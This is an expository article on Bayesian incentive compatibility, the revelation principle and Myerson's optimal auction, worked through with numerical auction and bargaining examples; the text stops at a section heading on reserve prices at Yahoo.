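# Bayesian incentive compatibility and the revelation principle when valuations are private

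## Private valuations and the meaning of Bayesian incentive compatibility

Mechanism design is the branch of economic theory that studies how to choose rules for people who know things the rule-maker does not. A standard example is a seller with one painting and two possible buyers. Each buyer knows what the painting is worth to them, but the seller does not. If the seller asks, a buyer who expects the answer to affect the price has a reason to name a low value. The seller can, however, choose the rules of sale, such as a fixed price, a round of sealed bids, or an open auction. Theorists call any such set of rules a mechanism. It specifies the messages each participant may send and how those messages determine the outcome and payments.

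Suppose a mechanism asks participants only to report their private information, and each knows their own valuation but only the probabilities of everyone else's. The mechanism is Bayesian incentive compatible if each participant does best on average by reporting truthfully when the others do too. The property also matters for other kinds of mechanism because, by the revelation principle, a truthful mechanism of this kind can reproduce the outcome of any equilibrium of any mechanism.

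Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that no single mind holds all the knowledge an economy must use. Separate people hold it as "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge", and somebody has to get it to whoever does the planning. He was writing during a long dispute over whether a socialist planner could do as well as a market. Leonid Hurwicz, the economist who did most to turn the question into mathematics, defined a mechanism in 1960 as a system of messages with a rule that assigns an outcome to every collection of them. Early work dealt mostly with the burden of communication and left incentives aside, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), written for the economics prize that Hurwicz shared with Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson.

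Hurwicz introduced incentives in a 1972 paper. Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin (1979), in *The Implementation of Social Choice Rules*, credit that paper with the term "incentive compatibility" and find a hint of the idea in his 1960 paper. His standard required truth to be each participant's best report whatever the others did. He proved that, under this standard, no incentive-compatible mechanism for an ordinary exchange economy can always reach an efficient outcome, one where nobody could gain without somebody else losing, if it must also leave nobody worse off for taking part. Later theorists asked how much more a weaker standard would allow, and the Bayesian one became the main candidate. Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2018), in *The Hurwicz Program, Past and Suggestions for the Future*, recall that Hurwicz was "not very keen" on Bayesian equilibrium.

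### Types and private values

*Optimal Auction Design* (Myerson, 1981) sets out the seller's problem in a form that suits most of what follows. Buyer i has a number tᵢ, the most that i would pay for the object given what i now knows. The seller does not know tᵢ but knows its lowest and highest possible values and its probability distribution. The seller's own valuation is publicly known. Theorists call an agent's private information the agent's type, so buyer i's type here is tᵢ.

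Myerson distinguishes two reasons a seller may not know tᵢ. Under "preference uncertainty", nobody else knows how much the buyer enjoys looking at the painting. Under "quality uncertainty", the buyer may know something about the painting itself, such as whether it is an old master or a copy. A buyer who learns that a rival would pay very little has no reason to change their own valuation if the two differ only in taste, but has reason to lower it if the rival might have discouraging information about the painting.

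In Myerson's notation, a buyer i who learned everyone's type would revise the valuation from tᵢ to tᵢ plus a term eⱼ(tⱼ) for each other buyer j. The function eⱼ measures how much the others would learn about quality from j's estimate. When every eⱼ is zero, values are private, meaning that the object's worth to buyer i depends only on tᵢ. Otherwise values are interdependent. Information about rivals can still matter to a buyer with private values. A buyer who found out that the other would pay only 30 might well lower a bid from 60 to 31, but the painting would be worth the same to that buyer as before.

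Palfrey and Srivastava (1989), in *Mechanism Design with Incomplete Information*, define private values for any set of alternatives, not only paintings. Values are private when each person's utility depends only on the outcome and that person's own private information.

### Beliefs, strategies and equilibrium

To decide how much to bid, buyer 1 has to guess buyer 2's value, then what buyer 2 guesses about buyer 1's value, and so on without end. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III. Part I*, thought this regress was the basic reason game theory had made so little progress on games whose players do not know each other's payoffs. His example was two firms that compete on price, each unsure of the other's costs.

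Harsanyi replaced the original game with one that opens with a lottery. The lottery draws a type for every player from a probability distribution that all the players know, and each player then sees only their own type. Everyone knows the rules of this second game but sees only part of the draw, as in a game of cards, so the ordinary tools of game theory apply. Economists now call the distribution the common prior. It ends the regress of beliefs about beliefs because anyone who knows it can work out what each type of each rival believes, including what that type believes about others' beliefs. Harsanyi also extended the theory to players whose beliefs do not fit any single distribution, though most work in mechanism design assumes a common prior.

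Harsanyi (1968), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players Part II*, then carried over the standard notion of equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, no player gains by changing strategy alone, and any Nash equilibrium of the game with the lottery yields an equilibrium of the original. A strategy here is a schedule with one message for each type the agent might have had, such as a bid for each possible value in a sealed-bid auction. The schedule has to cover types the agent does not have because rivals cannot tell which type they are facing and must weigh all of them. The schedules form a Bayesian Nash equilibrium when the message for every type of every agent maximizes that type's expected payoff, given the other agents' schedules and the prior.

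The basic model adds two assumptions. The first is independence, which means that a buyer's type carries no information about anyone else's. All types of an agent therefore hold the same beliefs about the others, so an agent can misreport only a private valuation, not private beliefs. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet gave the Bayesian condition a full formal treatment in their 1979 chapter, *On Bayesian Incentive Compatible Mechanisms*. They call independence "rather restrictive" but think it reasonable where everyone knows that a given random process produced the types.

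The second assumption is that payoffs are linear in money. A buyer with value t who gets the object with probability p and pays x on average has an expected payoff of t·p − x. The buyer is therefore risk-neutral, so a sure profit of 10 is as good as an even chance of 20 or nothing. The buyer's wealth also does not affect what the object is worth to them.

### Truthful reports: two standards, and the choice to take part

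In a direct mechanism, each agent's only message is a report of their type. An allocation rule p and a payment rule x describe the mechanism completely. For each list of reported types, p gives the probability pᵢ that agent i receives the object, and x gives the average amount xᵢ that agent i pays. In Myerson's version, a buyer may have to pay even without receiving the object. Agents can lie, and the designer cannot check their reports. The designer can only choose p and x to ensure that no agent gains by lying.

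The mechanism is Bayesian incentive compatible, or BIC, if for every agent i, every true type t and every false report s,

E[ t·pᵢ(t, t₋ᵢ) − xᵢ(t, t₋ᵢ) ] ≥ E[ t·pᵢ(s, t₋ᵢ) − xᵢ(s, t₋ᵢ) ].

Here t₋ᵢ denotes the types of all agents other than i, which with two buyers is simply the other buyer's value, and E is the average over those types, weighted by the prior. On the left, agent i reports t, receives the object with probability pᵢ(t, t₋ᵢ) and pays xᵢ(t, t₋ᵢ). On the right, the same agent reports s. The true value t multiplies the probability on both sides because a lie changes the agent's payment and chance of getting the object, but not what the object is worth to the agent. Both sides use the others' true types as their reports because the condition assumes that they are truthful. Palfrey and Srivastava point out that the condition does not restrict what an agent would want to do if the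 others were lying.

The inequality is easier to read in terms of averages. Let P(s) be agent i's overall chance of getting the object after reporting s, and let X(s) be the average payment. The condition becomes t·P(t) − X(t) ≥ t·P(s) − X(s). The mechanism is then a menu in which each report corresponds to some chance of the object at some average price, and BIC requires every type to like its own option at least as well as any other. Suppose one option is an even chance at an average price of 20, and another is certainty at 60. A buyer with value 70 expects 15 from the first and 10 from the second, while a buyer with value 100 expects 30 and 40. To get truthful reports, the designer has to give the even chance to the buyer with value 70 and certainty to the buyer with value 100.

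Dominant-strategy incentive compatibility, or DSIC, is the stricter standard, and it takes no expectation at all. For every t and s, and for every list r₋ᵢ of reports that the others might make, true or false,

t·pᵢ(t, r₋ᵢ) − xᵢ(t, r₋ᵢ) ≥ t·pᵢ(s, r₋ᵢ) − xᵢ(s, r₋ᵢ).

A fixed price makes truth-telling a dominant strategy. Suppose the designer asks a lone buyer for a value and sells the object for 50 if the report is 50 or more. The report determines whether a sale takes place but not the price, so a lie can only make the buyer miss a good purchase or make a bad one. Dominance is also, in substance, Hurwicz's original condition. He required truth-telling to be an equilibrium whatever the types turned out to be, without any probabilities, and d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet point out that this is equivalent to truth-telling being a dominant strategy.

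Every DSIC mechanism is BIC. If truthful reporting does at least as well as lying against every possible list of the others' reports, it also does at least as well on average under any prior. The converse does not hold, because a gain from lying against some types can be offset by a loss against others. But a mechanism that is BIC under every possible prior is also DSIC. Otherwise, some prior would put nearly all its weight on a case where lying is better, and the mechanism would not be BIC under that prior.

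Under the stricter standard of dominant-strategy incentive compatibility, Dasgupta and colleagues note, the designer need not know what agents believe about each other or understand their psychology beyond self-interest. They also note that in many economic settings no mechanism that meets this standard gives satisfactory results. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains that the Bayesian constraints are easier to satisfy because they have to hold only in expectation.

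Individual rationality requires that every agent be willing to take part. A buyer who stays away gets no object and pays nothing, a payoff of zero, so the condition is that E[ t·pᵢ(t, t₋ᵢ) − xᵢ(t, t₋ᵢ) ] ≥ 0 for every agent i and every type t. As in BIC, the agent knows t and averages over the others' types, which economists call the interim stage. A mechanism can satisfy interim individual rationality and still leave some buyers regretting that they took part, for instance by charging every bidder a fee that only the winner recovers.

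### A check with numbers

Myerson's Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (2007), gives an example small enough to check by hand. A seller owns an object that is worth either 0 or 80 dollars to the seller and either 100 or 20 dollars to the only buyer. Each value has probability one half, the two people's values are independent, and each person knows only their own. The designer is a mediator who asks each of them in confidence for their value. Under the plan Myerson calls "split-the-difference", the mediator recommends trade whenever the buyer's reported value exceeds the seller's, at a price halfway between the two.

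The plan looks fair and is individually rational, since an honest trader never sells below or buys above their own value. However, it is not BIC, because a seller whose value is 0 gains by lying. If he reports his value honestly, he sells at 10 to a buyer with value 20 and at 50 to a buyer with value 100, so he expects 30. If he claims 80, he loses the first sale but makes the second at 90, so he expects 45. By symmetry, a buyer with value 100 gains just as much by claiming 20.

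Myerson then changes the plan to remove the temptation. Two traders who report 0 and 100 still trade at 50. The price rises from 10 to 20 when the reports are 0 and 20, and falls from 90 to 80 when they are 80 and 100. In both of these cases, the mediator recommends trade with probability only 5/6. The table shows the expected profit of the seller whose value is 0 when the buyer is honest.

| Plan and report | Buyer's value is 20 | Buyer's value is 100 | Average |
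|---|---|---|---|
| Split the difference, seller reports 0 | 10 | 50 | 30 |
| Split the difference, seller reports 80 | 0 | 90 | 45 |
| Altered plan, seller reports 0 | 16.67 | 50 | 33.33 |
| Altered plan, seller reports 80 | 0 | 66.67 | 33.33 |

Under the altered plan, honesty and lying give the seller the same average payoff, which satisfies BIC because the inequality allows a tie. The plan is still not DSIC. Myerson notes that if the seller, before reporting, could learn that the buyer had reported 100, he would claim 80, because 66.67 is more than 50. Honesty is a best choice for him only because he has to report without knowing the buyer's report, so the 16.67 he would gain by lying in one case is exactly offset by the 16.67 he would lose in the other. The mediator therefore has to keep each trader's report from the other until both have reported.

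Whether a plan is BIC also depends on the prior. In the split-the-difference example, if the buyer's value is 100 with probability r instead of one half, a seller with value 0 expects 10 + 40r from honesty and 90r from claiming 80. Honesty is then at least as good whenever r is at most one fifth. If the chance that the seller's value is 0 is also at most one fifth, the buyer has no reason to lie either, and the plan that failed above is BIC with the same prices. A designer relying on the Bayesian standard therefore has to know the probabilities the agents themselves have in mind, a requirement that Dasgupta and colleagues counted against the standard in 1979.

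## A first-price auction turned into a truthful one

In a first-price sealed-bid auction, each bidder submits one bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays that bid. Bidders offer less than their full value, because winning at full value would bring no profit. The seller can write different rules under which bidders report their values honestly and the same person wins at the same price. The revelation principle is the general result that, for any Bayesian Nash equilibrium of any mechanism, there is a Bayesian incentive compatible (BIC) direct mechanism that produces the same outcome and payments for every combination of types.

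### The bids

Two risk-neutral bidders compete for a painting in a first-price auction. Their values are independent, and every value from 0 to 100 is equally likely. If bidder 2 always bids half her value, her bids are spread evenly between 0 and 50, so a bid of b from bidder 1 wins with probability b/50. If the painting is worth v to bidder 1, his expected profit is (b/50)(v − b). Since b and v − b always add up to v, and the product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal, his best bid is v/2. Bidding above 50 would only raise the price he pays, since 50 already wins for certain. By symmetry, bidding half her value is also bidder 2's best reply, so the two strategies form a Bayesian Nash equilibrium.

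It is also possible to find the one-half without guessing it. Suppose both bidders follow the same rising schedule β, with a bid of zero for a value of zero. A bidder with value v can imitate a bidder with value r by bidding β(r). That bid wins whenever the rival's value is below r, which has probability r/100, so the expected payoff is (r/100)(v − β(r)). In equilibrium the best value to imitate must be one's own, so the derivative with respect to r has to be zero at r = v:

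v − β(v) − v·β′(v) = 0.

The last two terms sum to minus the derivative of v·β(v), so that derivative equals v. Therefore v·β(v) = v²/2 and β(v) = v/2. The calculation treats each bid as a claim about the bidder's value, and in the truthful version of the auction bidders make that claim directly.

### The same auction, with the seller placing the bids

Under the new rules, the seller privately asks each bidder for their value. The seller halves each report, enters the result as that bidder's bid, and runs the old auction. The bidder with the higher report wins and pays half of that report, while the loser pays nothing.

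Suppose the rival is honest. A bidder with value v who reports r wins with probability r/100 and pays r/2, so the expected payoff is

(r/100)(v − r/2) = [v² − (v − r)²]/200.

The right-hand side is largest when r = v, because any lie makes the squared term positive. A lie of 20 costs the bidder 2 on average, whatever the bidder's value. The table shows this for a bidder with value 80.

| Report | Bid the seller enters | Chance of winning | Profit from winning | Expected payoff |
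|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 0.4 | 60 | 24 |
| 60 | 30 | 0.6 | 50 | 30 |
| 80 | 40 | 0.8 | 40 | 32 |
| 100 | 50 | 1.0 | 30 | 30 |

The honest bidder's expected payoff is 32, the same as from a bid of 40 in the original auction. If the two values are 80 and 60, the first bidder gets the painting for 40 under either set of rules. Every type is also as willing to take part as before, since an honest bidder with value v has an expected payoff of v²/200, which is never negative.

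### The general proof

Take any mechanism, with any messages, and any equilibrium of it. Write g for the rule that turns messages into an outcome and payments, and σᵢ(t) for the message that agent i sends in the equilibrium when i's type is t. The designer builds a direct mechanism h by the formula

h(t₁, …, tₙ) = g(σ₁(t₁), …, σₙ(tₙ)).

The designer collects the reported types, works out the message each type would have sent, and applies the old rule to those messages. In the auction, σᵢ(t) = t/2, so a bidder who reports t is treated as having bid t/2. Gitmez and Takala (2015), in *Review Notes*, describe this procedure as the designer playing the agent's equilibrium strategy for her.

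When everyone is honest, h gives the same result as the old equilibrium by construction, so it remains only to show that nobody gains by lying. Let uᵢ be agent i's utility, which depends on the result and on i's type. Because the strategies σ formed an equilibrium, a type t did at least as well with σᵢ(t) as with any other message m:

E[ uᵢ(g(σᵢ(t), σ₋ᵢ(t₋ᵢ)), t) ] ≥ E[ uᵢ(g(m, σ₋ᵢ(t₋ᵢ)), t) ].

Now suppose that this agent reports a false type s while the others are honest. The designer sends σᵢ(s) on the agent's behalf. But σᵢ(s) is one of the messages m that the agent could have sent in the original game, and the inequality already covers it. Putting σᵢ(s) in place of m gives

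E[ uᵢ(h(t, t₋ᵢ), t) ] ≥ E[ uᵢ(h(s, t₋ᵢ), t) ],

which is the BIC condition. In the 1981 auction paper, Myerson puts the argument in a phrase: a bidder who could gain by lying to the seller could have gained in the original auction by "lying to himself".

Agents usually have fewer ways to deviate in the direct mechanism than in the original one. In the sealed-bid auction a bidder could bid 70, but no report between 0 and 100 makes the seller enter a bid above 50. The proof does not depend on risk neutrality, independent types or private values. Myerson's version covers interdependent values, and Dasgupta and colleagues let each agent's beliefs vary with that agent's type.

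### What the designer gains

Myerson explains that without the revelation principle, finding the best auction seems unmanageable, because nothing limits the size or complexity of the strategies that an auction might offer. With it, the seller need only choose an allocation rule p and a payment rule x that satisfy BIC and individual rationality, with probabilities of winning that add up to at most one. Computer scientists teach this step as converting a game-theoretic problem into a decision-theoretic one, as in Brown University's *Mechanism Design and the Revelation Principle* (2025). The designer can check a list of inequalities instead of finding the equilibria of every candidate game.

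Gitmez and Takala's notes use a procurement problem to show how much the revelation principle narrows the search for a mechanism. A buyer wants goods from a supplier who privately knows whether its costs are high or low. Instead of searching through every payment schedule that sets a price for each quantity, the buyer can offer two options, one meant for each type of supplier. The buyer then chooses only two quantities and two payments, subject to four inequalities: two ensure that each type chooses the option meant for it, and two ensure that each type is willing to trade.

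The revelation principle is just as useful for proving that something is impossible. In *Resource Allocation Under Asymmetric Information*, Harris and Townsend (1981) prove that every equilibrium of every mechanism satisfies what they call self-selection, meaning that each agent prefers the result meant for their own type to that for any other type. Their theorem covers mechanisms with several rounds, in which agents learn from one another's earlier messages. Conversely, they prove that a single round of truthful reports can achieve any allocation that satisfies self-selection.

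Harris and Townsend illustrate this with a worker who alone knows how productive the work is. Output is effort multiplied by a productivity θ, which is either 2 or 4, and the worker's discomfort is the square of the effort. An employer who knew θ would ask for 2 units of output when θ is 2 and 8 units when θ is 4, and could pay just enough to cover the discomfort, which is 1 and 4 respectively. But the more productive worker can make 2 units with an effort of one half, at a discomfort of one quarter. By claiming to be the less productive type, this worker is paid 1 and comes out three quarters ahead, but would gain nothing by reporting honestly. No truthful direct mechanism can therefore implement the employer's plan, so no system of bonuses, haggling or repeated offers can either.

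### What the truthful auction does not give

The new auction is BIC, but it is not dominant-strategy incentive compatible (DSIC). Suppose a bidder with value 80 learns that the rival has reported 20. Reporting 80 wins the painting for 40, a profit of 40. Reporting 21 wins it for 10.50, a profit of 69.50. As in Myerson's mediation plan, honesty is best only for someone who has not seen the other report.

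When the designer simulates an auction's equilibrium, truth-telling in the direct version is the same kind of equilibrium as in the original. In an open ascending auction, the price rises until one bidder remains, and with private values it is a dominant strategy to stay in until the price reaches your value. In the direct version, the seller asks both bidders for their values, bids for each up to the reported value, and charges the winner the price at which the other dropped out. As with a fixed price, bidders cannot change what they pay for winning by changing their reports, so honesty is dominant. A designer who starts from the first-price auction, whose equilibrium depends on beliefs, gets only BIC, although the two auctions bring the seller the same average revenue by Myerson's revenue-equivalence theorem.

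The factor of one half is also specific to this setting. Suppose a third bidder joins, with a value drawn in the same way, and the seller still enters half of each report as the bid. Against two honest rivals, a report of r wins with probability (r/100)², so a bidder with value v has an expected payoff of (r/100)²(v − r/2), which is largest at r = 4v/3. A bidder with value 60 expects 10.8 from honesty and 12.8 from reporting 80, and anyone with a value above 75 would report 100, the maximum. Bidders exaggerate because the equilibrium bid in the original auction with three bidders is two thirds of one's value, and half of 4v/3 is 2v/3. If the seller entered two thirds of each report instead, honesty would again be the best reply to honest rivals.

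The revelation principle does not make bidders truthful in the original first-price auction, where they still bid half their values. A seller who wants truthful reports has to change the rules, but in practice may have no reason to do so. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains that theorists do not intend direct mechanisms as descriptions of real institutions. They solve the problem among direct mechanisms, where the mathematics is manageable, and then translate the solution into something more realistic, such as an auction with ordinary bids.

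### What the proof takes for granted

The proof is short partly because it assumes a lot about the designer and the agents. Five assumptions matter most, and economists have since studied what happens without each one.

The seller has to keep to the announced rule after hearing the reports. In the truthful auction, a seller who learns that the winner values the painting at 80 must still sell it for 40. A bidder who expected the seller to demand 79 instead would not report 80. The original mechanism may require the winner to reveal less. In an open ascending auction, the seller learns where the loser dropped out but not how high the winner would have gone, which the winner has to reveal in the direct version.

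*A single designer.* In the auction, a bidder's best bid depends only on the bidder's value and the rules of this one sale. If another gallery were selling a similar painting, the best bid would also depend on that gallery's terms. The bidder would then have information relevant to the sale that a report of value leaves out.

The proof assumes that messages are free and unrestricted, because its central step matches each lie with a message that the liar could have sent in the original game. Suppose the seller had accepted bids above 30 only with a bank's letter, and banks gave the letter only to people with a value above 60. A bidder with value 50 could not have bid 35. Once the seller replaces bids and letters with bare reports, the same bidder can claim a value of 70, and the original equilibrium does not guarantee that this lie is unprofitable. Similarly, if preparing a bid takes money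 or time, a seller who enters bids for people changes their payoffs, and the two mechanisms are no longer equivalent. The agents must also be able to describe their types completely, however complicated those types are.

To enter the right bids, the seller has to know that bidders halve their values, a strategy that depends on the number of bidders and the prior. Dasgupta and colleagues assume that the agents' beliefs are common knowledge, and suggest that a planner could make them so by publishing historical frequencies. They also consider agents who have beliefs about the messages others will send, with no account of the types behind them. Each new set of rules then comes with its own beliefs, and it may be impossible to reduce a mechanism to a direct one.

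The proof starts from one particular equilibrium and constructs a mechanism in which honesty is an equilibrium, possibly one among several. In *A Revelation Principle for (Boundedly) Bayesian Rationalizable Strategies*, Hammond (1989) complains that people often misread the principle as a sufficient condition for achieving an outcome, when it gives only a necessary one. If no truthful mechanism achieves an outcome, no mechanism does, but a truthful mechanism that could achieve it may still fail when agents expect one another to do something else. Hammond's remedy is to include an agent's beliefs about the others' behavior in the agent's type.

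Whether the construction works also depends on how agents are assumed to behave. Dasgupta and colleagues applied it to cautious agents, who judge each message by the worst result it might bring. It works when each type has a single best message by this standard. When agents have several, it can fail, and the paper gives a three-person example with outcomes that no truthful direct mechanism can reproduce.

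### Who found it

The first version of the revelation principle came from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who was studying elections. People had conjectured that no voting system could stop voters from misrepresenting their preferences to get a result they liked better. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved this for all nontrivial systems that leave nothing to chance. His proof used a more general theorem about game forms, which are games with rules and outcomes but no preferences attached. The theorem states that only trivial game forms give every player a dominant strategy whatever the players' preferences are.

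In *Allan Gibbard*, a set of lecture slides on the paper, Vlek writes the link between the two as v(P₁, …, Pₙ) = g(σ₁(P₁), …, σₙ(Pₙ)), where g is the game form, Pₖ is voter k's preference ranking, and σₖ turns that ranking into the strategy that honestly represents it. The function v is a voting scheme in which people state their rankings. This is the same construction as h above, with rankings in place of valuations. Dasgupta and colleagues later stated the dominant-strategy version for mechanisms in general. If every type of every agent has a dominant strategy, there is an equivalent direct mechanism in which telling the truth is a dominant strategy.

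Several people extended the revelation principle to Bayesian equilibrium at nearly the same time. In his Nobel lecture, Myerson lists Bengt Holmström in 1977, Robert Rosenthal in 1978, Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin in 1979, himself in 1979, and Harris and Townsend in 1981. He says they found it independently, building on Gibbard and on Robert Aumann's 1974 work on games. Publication dates give only a rough order. Myerson's 1977 discussion paper, *Incentive Compatability and the Bargaining Problem*, preceded his journal article by two years, and Harris and Townsend were presenting their work at conferences by April 1978. They report that they came across Myerson's paper only after writing an earlier version of their own. The researchers were working on different problems, including the control of organizations, the arbitration of disputes, bargaining, and the choice of social rules. Gitmez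 and Takala call the step "somewhat obvious" in hindsight, though it took years to discover.

Myerson extended the principle in 1982 to agents who also take actions that nobody else can observe, such as how hard to work. The designer is now a mediator who receives confidential reports and sends back confidential recommendations. Suppose that in a firm's equilibrium an employee overstates the difficulty of a job, the manager responds by asking for eight hours, and the employee works six. The mediator asks the employee how difficult the job is, works out how the employee would have exaggerated and how the manager would have responded, and recommends six hours. The employee has no reason to lie to the mediator or to disobey, because either would mean abandoning a strategy that was already the best available. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences credits Myerson with developing the principle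 in its greatest generality in this paper and in his papers of 1979 and 1986, which together cover private information, hidden actions and mechanisms with many stages.

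## The auction that earns a seller the most

When two bidders have values spread evenly between 0 and 100, the first-price auction of the painting brings the seller 33.33 on average. An entry fee, a minimum bid, a second round, or some untried set of rules might bring more. In his 1981 paper, Myerson worked out which auction earns the most. The revelation principle let him search only among pairs (p, x) that satisfy Bayesian incentive compatibility (BIC) and individual rationality. These conditions are linear in p and x, but there are infinitely many of them, one for every combination of a true value and a possible lie. Most of his derivation goes into replacing them with something simpler.

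The setting is still one of independent private values and risk-neutral bidders, and the seller has no use for the painting.

### What honesty requires

As before, P(s) is a bidder's chance of winning after reporting s when the others are honest. Let U(t) be the expected payoff of an honest bidder with value t. If a bidder with value t reports s, they win as often and pay as much as an honest bidder with value s, but the painting is worth t − s more to them each time they win. The lie therefore yields U(s) + (t − s)·P(s), and BIC becomes

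U(t) ≥ U(s) + (t − s)·P(s) for every t and s.

The same inequality must hold with t and s exchanged. For t greater than s, the two together give

(t − s)·P(s) ≤ U(t) − U(s) ≤ (t − s)·P(t).

In the first-price auction, for example, a bidder with value 60 wins with probability 0.6 and one with value 70 wins with probability 0.7. The expected payoff of the bidder with value 70 must be at least 6 higher, or they would bid as if their value were 60. It can be at most 7 higher, or the bidder with value 60 would bid as if their value were 70. The actual expected payoffs are 18 and 24.5, a difference of 6.5.

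Two conditions follow. Comparing the outer terms shows that P(s) cannot exceed P(t), so the chance of winning never falls as a bidder's value rises. Dividing by t − s and letting s approach t shows that the slope of U is P. If a is the lowest possible value, then

U(t) = U(a) + ∫ₐᵗ P(s) ds.

These conditions are also sufficient for BIC. If P never falls, the integral of P from s to t is at least (t − s)·P(s), which gives the original inequality, and a similar argument covers bidders who exaggerate. Since U never falls, individual rationality only requires U(a) ≥ 0.

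kcb (2008), in *Preliminary notes on auction design*, a set of lecture notes, gives a geometric version. Each possible report offers a payoff that is a straight line in the bidder's true value, with the chance of winning as its slope. An honest bidder always gets the highest line, so U is the upper edge of a family of lines. Such an edge is convex, meaning that its slope never falls.

### Payments follow from the allocation

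Since U(t) is t·P(t) minus the average payment X(t), the integral formula also determines the payment:

X(t) = t·P(t) − ∫ₐᵗ P(s) ds − U(a).

Once the seller has decided who gets the painting in each case, the only remaining choice is U(a), the lowest type's payoff. So two auctions that allocate the painting in the same way and give the lowest type the same payoff earn the same average revenue, a result called the revenue-equivalence theorem.

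When the higher of the two values always wins, P(t) is t/100 and the formula gives X(t) = t²/200, which is 32 for a bidder with value 80. In the first-price auction, this bidder wins with probability 0.8 and pays 40 when he wins. In an open ascending auction, he wins equally often and pays the rival's value, which also averages 40. If both bidders had to pay their bids, win or lose, he would bid 32. Each auction brings the seller 33.33 on average. William Vickrey had shown in 1961 that several standard auctions earn the same, and Myerson obtains Vickrey's results as a corollary. To earn more, the seller has to change who gets the painting.

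### The virtual value

The seller's average revenue from a bidder is the average of t·P(t), the value the bidder receives, minus the average of U(t), the part the bidder keeps. Let F(t) be the probability that the bidder's value is t or less, and let f(t) be the density. By the integral formula, P(s) contributes to the payoff of every type above s, and those types make up a share 1 − F(s) of the total. Changing the order of integration therefore turns the average of U(t) into U(a) + ∫ P(s)(1 − F(s)) ds, and the average revenue from the bidder is

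∫ [ t − (1 − F(t))/f(t) ]·P(t)·f(t) dt − U(a).

Economists call the expression in square brackets the virtual value. If we sum over bidders and set every U(a) to zero, the seller's expected revenue equals the expected virtual value of the winner, counted as zero when the painting stays unsold.

Suppose the seller gives bidders with values near t a slightly better chance of winning. The seller can charge those bidders about t for each unit of extra probability. But every bidder with a higher value could claim to be one of them, so the seller must leave all the higher types a little more surplus. There are (1 − F(t))/f(t) higher types for each bidder at t, so the virtual value is t − (1 − F(t))/f(t). When it is negative, selling to that type loses the seller more revenue from higher types than it brings in.

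The winner's payment equals the winner's virtual value on average, but usually not in any particular sale. In the uniform example, a lone buyer who faces a price of 50 pays that price whether their value is 60 or 100, although their virtual value is 20 in the first case and 100 in the second.

The derivation also assumes that bidders' values are independent, because P(s) must be the same whether a bidder who reports s is honest or lying. If values are correlated, the formula no longer limits the seller's revenue, and the seller can sometimes take the bidders' entire gain.

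### A reserve price of 50

The seller can now choose the winner separately for each list of reports, giving the painting to the bidder with the highest virtual value and keeping it if no virtual value is positive. This rule is BIC if a bidder's chance of winning never falls as their value rises, which is certain when the virtual value increases with t. Myerson calls such cases regular. In these cases, the payment formula makes the winner pay the lowest value they could have reported and still won.

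When values are spread evenly between 0 and 100, a bidder with value t has a virtual value of t − (100 − t) = 2t − 100. This is positive when t is above 50 and highest for the bidder with the highest value. The best auction is therefore a second-price auction with a reserve price of 50. The highest bidder wins if they bid at least 50, and pays the second-highest bid or 50, whichever is greater.

A single buyer faces a price of 50, buys half the time, and brings the seller 25 on average. Myerson points out that an efficient seller who valued the painting at zero would have to sell it to the buyer at any positive reported value, so the buyer would report a value close to zero. With two bidders, the reserve price changes revenue as follows.

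| Values | Probability | Average price, no reserve | Average price, reserve of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both below 50 | 1/4 | 16.67 | 0 (unsold) |
| One below, one above | 1/2 | 25 | 50 |
| Both above 50 | 1/4 | 66.67 | 66.67 |
| All cases | 1 | 33.33 | 41.67 |

Suppose two bidders have private values drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 100. In a second-price auction, a reserve price of 50 loses the seller a sale a quarter of the time, but half the time it raises the price from an average of 25 to 50. Expected revenue is 41.67. The same reserve yields the same expected revenue in a first-price auction, where it leads bidders to bid more. A bidder with value 80, for example, bids 55.63 instead of 40.

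The reserve price does not depend on the number of bidders, because it is the price a seller would set for one buyer alone. Its effect shrinks quickly as bidders are added. With n bidders the painting stays unsold with probability (1/2)ⁿ, and with six bidders the reserve raises revenue only from 71.43 to 71.65. Jeremy Bulow and Paul Klemperer proved in 1996 that, when bidders are alike and the distribution is regular, adding one bidder raises revenue at least as much as setting the best reserve price. Two bidders without a reserve bring in 33.33, compared with 25 from one bidder with a reserve, and three without a reserve bring in 50, compared with 41.67 from two with one. A seller who adds a bidder instead of setting a reserve also does not need to know the distribution.

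Although Myerson searched among all BIC mechanisms, the auction he found is also dominant-strategy incentive compatible (DSIC), a stricter standard, because bidders cannot change what they pay for winning, just as they cannot change a fixed price. Myerson notes that if the seller designs the auction with the wrong densities, bidders still have no reason to lie or stay away, and the mistake only reduces revenue.

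### Unequal bidders and irregular distributions

When bidders' values are drawn from different distributions, the seller may earn the most by sometimes selling to someone who does not value the painting most. Suppose bidder 1's value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 100 and bidder 2's between 0 and 200. Their virtual values are 2t − 100 and 2t − 200, so bidder 2 needs a value at least 50 higher than bidder 1's to win. If the values are 80 and 120, bidder 1 wins and pays 70, whereas an ordinary second-price auction would have sold to bidder 2 for 80. The seller gains when bidder 2's value is 150 and bidder 1's is still 80, because bidder 2 then pays 130 instead of 80. Myerson explains the bias against the bidder with the higher range as a way to discourage that bidder from understating a high value.

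In irregular cases, the virtual value falls over part of the range of possible values. Suppose a bidder's value lies between 0 and 50 with probability 4/5 and between 50 and 100 with probability 1/5, spread evenly within each half. The virtual value is 2t − 62.5 in the lower half and 2t − 100 in the upper half, so it drops from 37.5 to 0 at 50. A seller who ranked bidders by virtual value would prefer a bidder with value 48, whose virtual value is 33.5, to one with value 60, whose virtual value is 20. The bidder with value 60 would do better by claiming 48.

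Myerson's solution, called ironing, gives every value in a range around the drop the same priority, equal to the average virtual value over that range. In this example the range runs from 43.75 to 62.5 and the priority is 25, which is also the virtual value at both ends. Two bidders whose values fall within the range are equally likely to win, whichever value is higher. The seller would like the chance of winning to fall as values rise over this range, but that would violate BIC, so a constant chance is the best available choice.

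### Reserve prices at Yahoo

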